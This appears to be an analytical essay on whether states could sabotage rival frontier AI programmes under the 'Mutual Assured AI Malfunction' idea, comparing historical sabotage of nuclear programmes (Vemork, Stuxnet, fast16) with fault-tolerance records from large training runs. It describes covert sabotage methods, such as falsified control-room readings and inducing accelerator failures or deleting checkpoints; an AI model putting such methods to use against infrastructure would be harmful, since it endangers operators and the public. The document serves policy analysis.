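# Sabotage of rival AI programmes and the isolation of frontier training: how practical is each?

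## What does it mean to sabotage a rival's AI programme, and who says it would be easy?

A state sabotages a rival's AI programme when it deliberately slows, spoils or halts the rival's work on advanced AI. It may target the computers, their electricity supply, the data, the software or the staff. Debate grew after March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states could disrupt one another's most ambitious AI projects fairly easily, and that the threat of disruption would discourage any of them from racing for dominance. The claim most needs testing against programmes backed by a great power's money and security services, because rivals would have the strongest reason to stop those.

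### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. A trained model consists of its weights, so anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

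According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin building a model by collecting, cleaning and filtering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, they pass billions or trillions of examples through the network. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips, such as graphics processors, that do the calculations. A computation like this, which produces a model, is called a training run. During the run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart from one after a failure.

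Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. This later stage takes less computation than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and web access, and deploy it within the company or to customers. They continue to adjust it after deployment and can keep it current for some time without repeating pre-training.

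*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, raises the possibility that large pre-training runs would be relatively easy to sabotage, if dangerous capabilities require them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An attacker who prepares for one enormous pre-training run may therefore be targeting a stage that contributes a shrinking share of the model's capability.

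Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) summarises work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, who list what a country needs for its own AI capability: accelerators, electricity, water, data and a skilled workforce. They treat each as a point where an adversary can apply pressure. Their estimates cover eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon and Anthropic use, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. The Stargate site of OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. The densest racks of accelerators need liquid cooling, so older data centres cannot house them without rebuilding. A rival can easily find sites like these because their locations are fixed and known.

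### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt was chief executive of Google for ten years, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Because the rivals could not rely on a promise not to use these advantages, they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that foresaw this would hesitate to start. The three authors called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and held that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

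MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly, so under MAIM a rival has to act before the superior system exists.

The means of sabotage escalate from espionage, which does no damage but lets a state learn what its rival is doing, to covert sabotage, then overt cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres, which the proposal reserves as a last resort. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), adds the assassination of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would wreck electronics across a continent. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one before it.

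*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the proposal against its critics, gives several reasons why sabotage would be easy. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", so capable states can get at their information. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Defending against all of this would take time and effort that a company racing its rivals would rather spend on getting ahead.

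These reasons support different steps of the ladder. The size of the buildings is relevant to missile strikes but is weak evidence that an intruder could damage a training run unnoticed. Lax security is good evidence that spies can read a company's files, but spoiling the work is harder than reading files. A blockade of chips is economic coercion, and a state with a large stock of accelerators could go on training for a while without new ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that defence would be slow and costly in the near term, which leaves open what a government might pay for once it took the threat seriously.

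The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes deterrence as one party communicating a red line and credibly committing to penalise whoever crosses it. In MAD the red line is a nuclear attack and the penalty is retaliation. In MAIM the saboteur acts pre-emptively, striking a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves offer a different parallel, the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reject the comparison with MAD, while the proposal's defenders answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor knowledge of who carried out an attack.

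Early support for the proposal came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, which describes it as "a call to action". The fund is allied to Hendrycks's own organisation, and its endorsement adds no independent evidence. The idea has since reached the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a scenario exercise on when Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most tasks), and what means it might use. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, on the options. These are infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and then bombs and missiles, which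 he calls the most dangerous course. The headline is stronger than the passages beneath it. Planning an exercise does not imply a belief that the operation would work, and other strategists would put the effort elsewhere. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), for example, favour making America's own AI industry more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

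### Covert and overt action

Covert sabotage is damage that the saboteur intends to keep unnoticed, or at least untraceable. The damage can keep accumulating as long as the victim doesn't notice it. A victim that finds the damage will start repairing it and tighten its defences, but may hesitate to retaliate if it cannot identify the culprit. An overt attack is a cyber or military attack with obvious effects, and it can do more harm at once than covert sabotage.

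Iran provided an example of overt sabotage on 1 March 2026, when it targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reports that this caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but did not carry this out. The episode shows that cheap drones can reach expensive data centres. But an interruption to cloud services is not the same as a lost training run, and the Gulf sites are much closer to Iran than Indiana or Texas is to any likely attacker.

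If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. A government may be willing to risk a deniable intrusion to disrupt a rival's research, but not a war.

### What counts as a national programme

A well-resourced national programme could be a single project that the state owns, funds and guards, or a group of private companies that the state finances, supplies or protects. No major power fits either description exactly.

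China is the usual example of central direction. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that China pursues a "full-stack" approach, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications, and that its policymakers are not aiming at AGI. CNAS is more guarded, concluding that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

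In the United States private companies make many of the key decisions, but official language has moved towards a state-led model. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the policy, recounts that a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in late 2024, and that the order launching the Genesis Mission a year later compared its task to the wartime atomic bomb project. Such comparisons express ambition but do not in themselves put any company under state command. An attack might do more to bring that about. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China begins to sabotage American projects, so even if the first target was a lightly guarded company, later attempts could face government opposition.

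### When is sabotage practical?

Sabotage is practical if the attacker can gain access to the target, cause a setback that is significant relative to the rival's lead, repeat the sabotage after the rival discovers it, and gain more from the operation than it loses. An operation that fails any one of these conditions can be pointless, however technically impressive it is.

Access depends on the defender's choices as well as the attacker's skill. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that for a regime of mutual sabotage to hold, security must be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. Some of MAIM's own recommendations are designed to keep projects within that narrow range. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could take as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes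 that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue Security Level 5, the top level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could expect to withstand the most capable states. A state that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might well refuse to stay this vulnerable.

A setback is the delay an operation causes, measured from the attack until the programme regains the lost ground. Damage in dollars is a poor guide to its length, because a rich programme may quickly replace expensive equipment but struggle to replace something cheaper. For Delaney, sabotage matters if it delays the rival by at least six months. He estimates about a 60% chance that China would cause such a delay if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. This estimate combines China's ability to cause the delay with its willingness to do so, and his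 stated doubts are mostly about its willingness.

Six months is a sensible yardstick, but the effect of a six-month delay depends on the rival's lead. If the rival is four months ahead, the delay puts it two months behind, provided that the saboteur's own programme keeps its pace. If the rival is a year ahead, it keeps a six-month lead. Wildeford and Delaney have judged the United States and China to be only months apart, so even a modest delay could change which is ahead. A country with no competitive programme of its own would gain time from a delay but no lead, and would need some use for that time.

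An attacker would usually need to strike more than once, because few single operations would delay a rival for long enough. Three setbacks of two months add up to six months, but only if the attacker can get in three times. Once the defenders discover an intrusion, they can close the route, search for others and change how they work, so the second attempt is normally harder than the first.

The drawbacks for the saboteur include the effort of preparation, the loss of a source of intelligence if the victim expels the intruder, and above all the victim's retaliation. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, whereas strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. A state would also compare sabotage with the alternatives. If it can steal the leader's model weights, it may prefer to follow close behind, and would then have good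 reason to leave the leader's programme running.

### Delaying a programme and stopping it

To stop a programme rather than delay it, a saboteur must either keep causing damage faster than the owners can repair it or persuade them to give up. Advocates of MAIM mostly claim only that sabotage can cause delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement, and they say the proposal would be useful even against a rival who pressed on. Evidence that an operation delayed a programme by several months would support that hope, but it would not show that sabotage can hold everyone back indefinitely.

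There are three main reasons to doubt that well-resourced programmes are as exposed as the proposal assumes. First, a state might train its models on an isolated network. In the extreme case the network is air-gapped, meaning it has no physical connection to the outside and data must be carried across by hand. Second, the state might have several companies working at many sites, so that harm to one leaves the others running. Third, a finished model is a set of numbers, so its owners can keep copies far from the machines that produced it, and competitors can steal it or train their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

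## What have covert operations achieved against other state programmes?

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which has left an unusually large public record. Governments have used similar methods against other weapons programmes since the Second World War. We know a fair amount about what the saboteurs broke, but much less about how long they delayed the programmes.

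### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists in the Second World War wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for an experimental nuclear reactor. Their main source was a hydroelectric plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. Britain tried to land troops by glider in November 1942, but the gliders crashed and none of the men who landed survived. In February 1943 a small team of Norwegian commandos entered the plant, blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, destroyed about 500 kilograms of the product and escaped.

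The Germans had the plant working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying its remaining stock to Germany in February 1944. The raid therefore gained the Allies a few months, and they had to strike twice more, once openly, to make the loss permanent. Historians cannot easily estimate how much the loss delayed a German bomb, because the German project was small, never built a working reactor, and might well have failed even with a full supply of heavy water.

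### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes the software mainly to the United States and Israel. According to the journalists' accounts it retells, the Bush administration was reluctant to back an Israeli air strike and doubted that negotiation would be enough, so the president asked for a third option.

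Stuxnet took years to prepare. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter, who has written a book about the operation, reports that the developers registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and ran a test in the United States in early 2006. Bush authorised the operation after he saw the results.

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the software inside. According to Zetter, a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that in 2009 the attackers might have infected the personal computers of plant staff, who then unknowingly carried the software in on a removable drive. The two accounts are compatible, because the attackers used more than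 one version over several years.

An early version of Stuxnet secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, that made up one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that this could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators grew suspicious. A later version sped the centrifuges up towards their breaking point for 15 minutes, left them alone for about 27 days, slowed them sharply for 50 minutes, and then waited again. Meanwhile, according to Aanonsen, the control room displayed readings recorded weeks earlier, and managers blamed the damage on human error.

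The Stuxnet operation was exposed because the software spread. Maschmeyer recounts in *The Subversive Trilemma* that a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. By then it had been operating in Iran for nearly three years.

### Did Stuxnet delay enrichment?

Most of the evidence of damage comes from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. In early November 2009, all 18 cascades in one section, module A26, were enriching uranium or ready under vacuum. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of them. Albright and colleagues inferred that it had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. But according to officials close to the IAEA, up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year in normal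 use. Stuxnet may have broken roughly as many in a few months as normally broke in a year.

Even that is an inference, because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the particular motor controllers that Stuxnet looks for, although the speeds written into the code closely match those of the Iranian machines. Poor manufacturing could also have caused the failures, but it would not easily explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. Iranian officials had reason to play down any damage. The president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

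The length of the setback depends on whether one counts idle cascades or enriched uranium. Six of module A26's cascades were still out of use in late August 2010, almost ten months after the November inspection, so by the first measure the attack held back part of the plant for most of a year. But the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, the product that Iran was accumulating, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher afterwards. A draft report from Albright's institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), concluded that the worm slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the growth of the stockpile.

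Although output rose, it might have risen faster without the attack. The centrifuges seem to have been working badly. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that Iran was producing about 150 kilograms a month but needed disproportionately more centrifuges (5,860) to do it than a year earlier. Stuxnet may have contributed to this, but so may ageing machines or ordinary faults.

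Barzashka is more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She calls the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She thinks Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons: the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and after its discovery Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker because Iran was already expanding the plant before anyone found Stuxnet.

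The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes a position between these. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he concludes that Stuxnet at best temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. The same Cato commentary says Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. The control-systems specialist Langner (2013) is more favourable, concluding in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* that cyberweapons work and will matter greatly in future military strategy. The two views are compatible, because software can break guarded machinery on an isolated network, as Stuxnet did, without slowing the growth of Iran's stockpile. None of this evidence establishes that Stuxnet delayed Iran's output of enriched uranium by six months, the yardstick Delaney proposed for AI.

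According to Zetter, Stuxnet was meant to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations, much as Hendrycks and Khoja hope to buy time for an agreement on AI. Iran accepted a partial freeze in November 2013, but by then it had almost ten times as much uranium as in 2008, so it is hard to credit Stuxnet with the deal.

Zetter argues that the operation's discovery continued to hurt the programme, because Iranian engineers could no longer trust their equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something failed. But Aanonsen reports claims that Iran's security services then made cyber defence and attack a priority, and that Iran soon used data-wiping malware of its own.

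### Tampered supplies and explosions

Stuxnet was one part of a longer campaign. Iran had to buy equipment abroad, often through smugglers, which gave foreign intelligence services a chance to tamper with it. Albright and colleagues mention reports that one such service sabotaged power units from Turkey in use at the Natanz pilot plant, with limited damage. They give more credit to the wider effort, both open and secret, to block Iran's purchases, which they say significantly slowed the centrifuge programme. At Natanz, obstructing supplies may have delayed Iran more than malware did.

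Later saboteurs used explosives. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Another blast and a blackout followed in April 2021. Iranian officials first denied that the second incident had harmed the site, but later acknowledged damage to the centrifuges.

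Nearly two decades of covert action did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States still thought they needed to bomb it. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* states that by June 2025 Iran had produced about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons-grade. The Council on Foreign Relations records that Israel openly attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites that month, and did so again with the United States in February 2026.

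### fast16

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described another sabotage program, fast16, whose code dates from 2005, when Stuxnet was being prepared. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16 tampered with software for high-precision calculations and copied itself around a facility so that every computer there would produce the same wrong results. Repeating a calculation on a second machine would therefore not reveal the error.

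A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* found that the program targets LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial engineering packages that simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It interferes only when the user is modelling a high-explosive detonation and the material inside passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion, which one type of nuclear weapon uses to set off its core. From that point, fast16 reduces some of the calculated values, such as the pressure in the uranium.

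Fast16 carries separate instructions for up to ten versions of the two packages. Symantec takes this as a sign that the attackers followed their target's software updates over several years. The attackers also built fast16 to stay inside the network it had entered. It remained unknown to the public for about two decades, whereas Stuxnet escaped and was found in three years.

All this comes from the code, which other specialists can examine. Who wrote it is less certain. A hacking tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2017 refers to fast16, which suggests that the agency or an ally wrote the malware. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls fast16 "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin" in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). Symantec names neither an author nor a victim.

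Iran is the most likely target, but this is unproven. Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain of it, yet it also quotes Albright saying he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He points to Iran because of the date, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers must have had. Iranian researchers also used both software packages at the time. These reports agree, but they are not fully independent, because Symantec thanks Albright's institute for its expertise and Zetter relies on him for much of the nuclear interpretation.

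In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security firm Antiy praises the technical quality of SentinelOne's research but argues that publishing it served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. Antiy also rejects the claim that fast16 moves the start of state cyber sabotage back by five years. Zetter largely agrees on this point, since work on Stuxnet was already under way in 2005.

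It is not even clear whether fast16 made simulations look worse or better than they should have. In Zetter's account, it made successful simulations look like failures, so that engineers would waste time correcting a sound design. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or results that made no sense. In its own test, the tampering made the uranium appear more compressed than it should have been. Its analysts also noticed that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed something odd, blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one, which the attackers then targeted too.

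Symantec thinks that fast16 would probably have delayed the construction of a weapon, and Albright believes that it could have been very disruptive. Both are judgements about the tool's expected effect, and no one has measured an actual setback. It is also unclear how much of a weapons programme Iran had at the time. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies held that it resumed in 2005. Albright believes that the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of physical tests, which would have made the simulations more valuable to the engineers. The closest known precedent for a silent fault in AI training is fast16, but it shows only that a state could build such a tool and keep it hidden.

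### North Korea, the Soviet Union and China

North Korea was harder to enter than Iran. News reports in 2015, citing unnamed officials, described a failed American attempt around 2010 to use a version of Stuxnet against its nuclear programme. The attackers could not reach the programme's key machines. In 2017 American journalists reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme in 2014. Many test launches failed in that period, especially those of the Musudan missile. But the Musudan used a difficult engine derived from an old Soviet design, and specialists disagreed over whether sabotage or bad engineering caused the failures. North Korea moved to a different engine and tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. If sabotage caused the earlier failures, it gained the United States perhaps a year or two against one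 design.

Little sabotage of the Soviet bomb programme is publicly known. In March 1945 American aircraft bombed a uranium-processing works at Oranienburg, near Berlin, to keep it out of Soviet hands, but Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide elsewhere in Germany. After that the United States had few agents in the Soviet Union and knew little about how fast the work was going. American analysts thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953, but it took place in August 1949. With an estimate four years off, the United States was in no position to time an attack on the programme. Soviet spies had obtained American bomb designs, which helped the Soviet programme more than sabotaging the American one would have.

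The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered crippling China's nuclear weapons programme between 1961 and 1964. Officials discussed air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan and joint action with Moscow. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. Opponents of an attack argued that American intelligence might not know of every important site, that China would rebuild, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk of war. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against a surprise attack, and China exploded its first bomb a month later.

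The United States never sabotaged the Chinese nuclear programme, so the case offers little evidence of whether sabotage would have worked. Some American officials regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, but the government preferred to live with it rather than act against a large, determined state. Supporters of MAIM could answer that superintelligence would threaten rivals far more than a handful of Chinese bombs did, so a rival would accept greater risks to stop it.

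### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations often disappoint because they rely on secretly exploiting flaws in a system that someone else designed and can repair. Attackers have to study the system, enter unseen and stay unseen until they act. This limits an operation's speed (the time from its beginning to its effect), intensity (how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach) and control (the attackers' hold over the system and over what happens once they interfere with it). Maschmeyer argues that improving any one of these usually weakens the other two. A rushed operation is more likely to contain mistakes, while a more ambitious one touches more machines and is more likely to be noticed. Careful preparation reduces both risks but takes time, as with Stuxnet, which took five years to develop.

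Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine, where the attackers had the advantage of knowing the language, having spies inside Ukrainian institutions and dealing with a good deal of Russian technology. An attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election took three months to prepare, and the Ukrainians undid the damage within 20 hours. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took 19 months and its effects lasted six hours. A more ambitious attack on the grid in 2016 took 31 months, and Ukrainian engineers restored power in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of all three as negligible.

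Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer underrates what cyber operations can achieve, because attackers can hit many systems at once and the effects of repeated operations can add up. Healey also suspects that the results so far look modest partly because states have not yet pursued higher-stakes goals. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that these operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

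If he is right, MAIM relies on covert action under the worst conditions. A state that decided to sabotage a rival only when superintelligence seemed close would need a large effect quickly. An operation that took two years to prepare would be too late if the rival needed only one year to finish. The project's owners would also be watching for trouble.

Maschmeyer counts time from the start of an operation, but a state could begin one long before deciding to do any damage. An intelligence service that had spent years inside an AI company would already have done much of the slow work. It would still have to keep up with changes in the company's hardware and software, as fast16's developers apparently did for their target. Power cuts are also a demanding test of covert sabotage, because the victim knows at once that something has happened. Research may be more vulnerable to small errors that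 nobody notices for months.

### How far the comparison reaches

Most of these targets were weaker than a great power's AI programme would be. Iran worked under sanctions, with unreliable centrifuges and smuggled equipment. When Siemens stopped selling it industrial controllers, Iran could not openly buy others of the same quality. Germany relied on one heavy-water plant in a hostile country. A wealthy state can keep spare equipment, pay for repairs and have its own security services investigate. If Iran could replace 1,000 centrifuges within months, the United States or China would probably recover from comparable damage at least as quickly. The exception is equipment that cannot be bought at short notice, which may include the most advanced accelerators.

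In another respect, the nuclear cases may understate what sabotage could do to AI. A delay of half a year could make a leading AI programme lose its lead. Iran could lose the same time and still end up with the same stockpile and bargaining power, because it was not racing a rival a few months ahead or behind.

The public record is also badly skewed. Operations become known when malware spreads beyond its target, as Stuxnet did, when someone leaks a document, or when a government wants credit. A success that the victim mistook for bad luck may never come to light, and until April 2026 any list of past operations would have omitted fast16. Failures are just as easy to miss, since an intruder who never reaches the target leaves little to report. Governments on both sides also have reasons to mislead. Even for Stuxnet, the most heavily studied case, Aanonsen describes the sources as "opaque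 and selectively available". Nobody can calculate a success rate from such material, or say with confidence whether the missing cases would make covert sabotage look more or less effective. There is also no well-documented case of sabotage substantially delaying a rich great power's major strategic programme, the kind of target that matters most for AI.

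## How long would a lost run or a damaged site hold a programme back?

AI developers have published detailed records of ordinary breakdowns, and order books show how long some of the main equipment takes to replace. These sources allow a rough estimate of how long an attack would delay an AI programme. The delay could range from minutes for a failed chip to a year or more for a wrecked site with no substitute.

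### Replacing the parts of a site

Of the things a large training site needs, electrical equipment has the longest well-documented waits. The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for a power transformer, the device that changes the voltage between the grid and the site, and 144 weeks for the larger transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Balaraman's *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*, written for Reuters, reports that the wait for these larger units had passed 160 weeks by early 2026. The wait for high-voltage circuit breakers rose from 77 weeks in 2023 to 125 in late 2025.

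Most of the wait for a large transformer is time spent in a queue. CNews' *Парадокс века* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that building one takes three to six months. A government could therefore shorten the wait considerably by moving its own order to the front, taking a unit from a less urgent project or keeping spares. The Trump administration has already used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to support American makers of grid equipment. Materials might still hold up an urgent order, since only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. Even so, a national programme would probably wait less than the 128 weeks an ordinary customer can expect in peacetime.

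The wait for accelerators is harder to establish, because the largest customers negotiate deliveries privately. It also changes quickly. In early 2024, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had fallen to three or four months, from eight to eleven a few months before. A developer can replace a few hundred damaged accelerators from its spares, but if it lost several hundred thousand at once, it would have to compete for a large share of the world's new supply or take machines from other work.

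A new data centre takes roughly two years to build, according to the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). Moving into an existing building would be quicker, but few have the liquid cooling that the densest racks need.

Software is the easiest part to replace if the developer keeps clean copies, and staff may be the hardest. In *AI Sovereignty*, the Maryland and Sandia study mentioned earlier, Clancy and Naugle (2026) say that training more specialists is slow and expensive for a country. They add that so few people can design and train frontier models that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

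### Why a crash costs so little

In most large training runs, all the accelerators have to work in step, so if one fails, the whole run stops. With tens of thousands of accelerators, this happens several times a day, so developers have had to make recovery routine. Monitoring software finds and removes the faulty machine, a spare takes its place, and the run restarts from the latest checkpoint.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training at Meta on about 16,000 accelerators. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and roughly 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and its engineers had to make significant manual interventions only three times.

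Developers have since improved on this. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600 accelerators that spent 97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance keeps tested spare machines switched on and stores copies of each checkpoint in different parts of the cluster so that one fault cannot destroy them all. If new code causes a failure, the system can return to the previous version. Saving a checkpoint after every training step slows the run by less than 1%.

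Recovery gets harder as training runs grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. With 100,000, they estimate that something would fail every 18 minutes and that restarting everything would take 10 minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful training. Meta therefore divided the accelerators into groups that each train on a share of the data. When one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group later copies the model's current state from them. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Meta measured the pause on 98,000 accelerators, but it tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 and extrapolated.

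*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions several covert methods of sabotage, including making a rival's accelerators fail more often. Suppose a saboteur doubled the failure rate and each extra failure lost as much time as an ordinary one. By these figures, a 90-day run would take about four days longer on Meta's 32,000-accelerator job and about a month longer on 100,000 accelerators, even with the improved method. The largest runs are therefore the most exposed to this kind of harassment. But Meta logs its interruptions by cause and isolates faulty machines, so its engineers would probably notice a doubling and look for the reason.

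Accidents are also an imperfect guide to sabotage because they usually affect a few machines at a time, whereas an attacker might damage many together. Wan and colleagues note that no developer has enough spares to replace a whole cluster. Copies of a checkpoint on neighbouring machines allow a quick restart after a chip fails, but a fire that destroyed the cluster would destroy them too, and an intruder might try to delete them. Developers can guard against both by keeping further copies off site and off the network. A checkpoint is often terabytes in size, but storing it costs little compared with the run.

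### Calculating a setback

The setback from an attack has three parts:

setback = time to detect the damage + time to repair it + time to redo lost work

At the end of this period, the run is back where it stood when the attack began. If a developer unknowingly spends 20 days training a spoiled model, those days count once, as time to detect. The last part covers only sound work from before the attack that the developer also lost. Since an attack may fail, a planner would multiply the result by the chance of success:

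expected setback = chance of success × setback

The table applies the first formula to some invented cases. All but the crash use a run that should last 90 days.

| Case | Detect | Repair | Redo | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, with hourly checkpoints | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 30 minutes on average | about 50 minutes |
| Hidden fault from day 30, found on day 50; old checkpoints kept | 20 days | 3 days | less than an hour | 23 days |
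| Same fault, but no checkpoint from before day 30 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 days | 53 days |
| Site wrecked on day 60; equal capacity free elsewhere | minutes | 3 weeks | less than an hour | 3 weeks |
| Site wrecked on day 60; no spare capacity | minutes | 1 year | less than an hour | 1 year |

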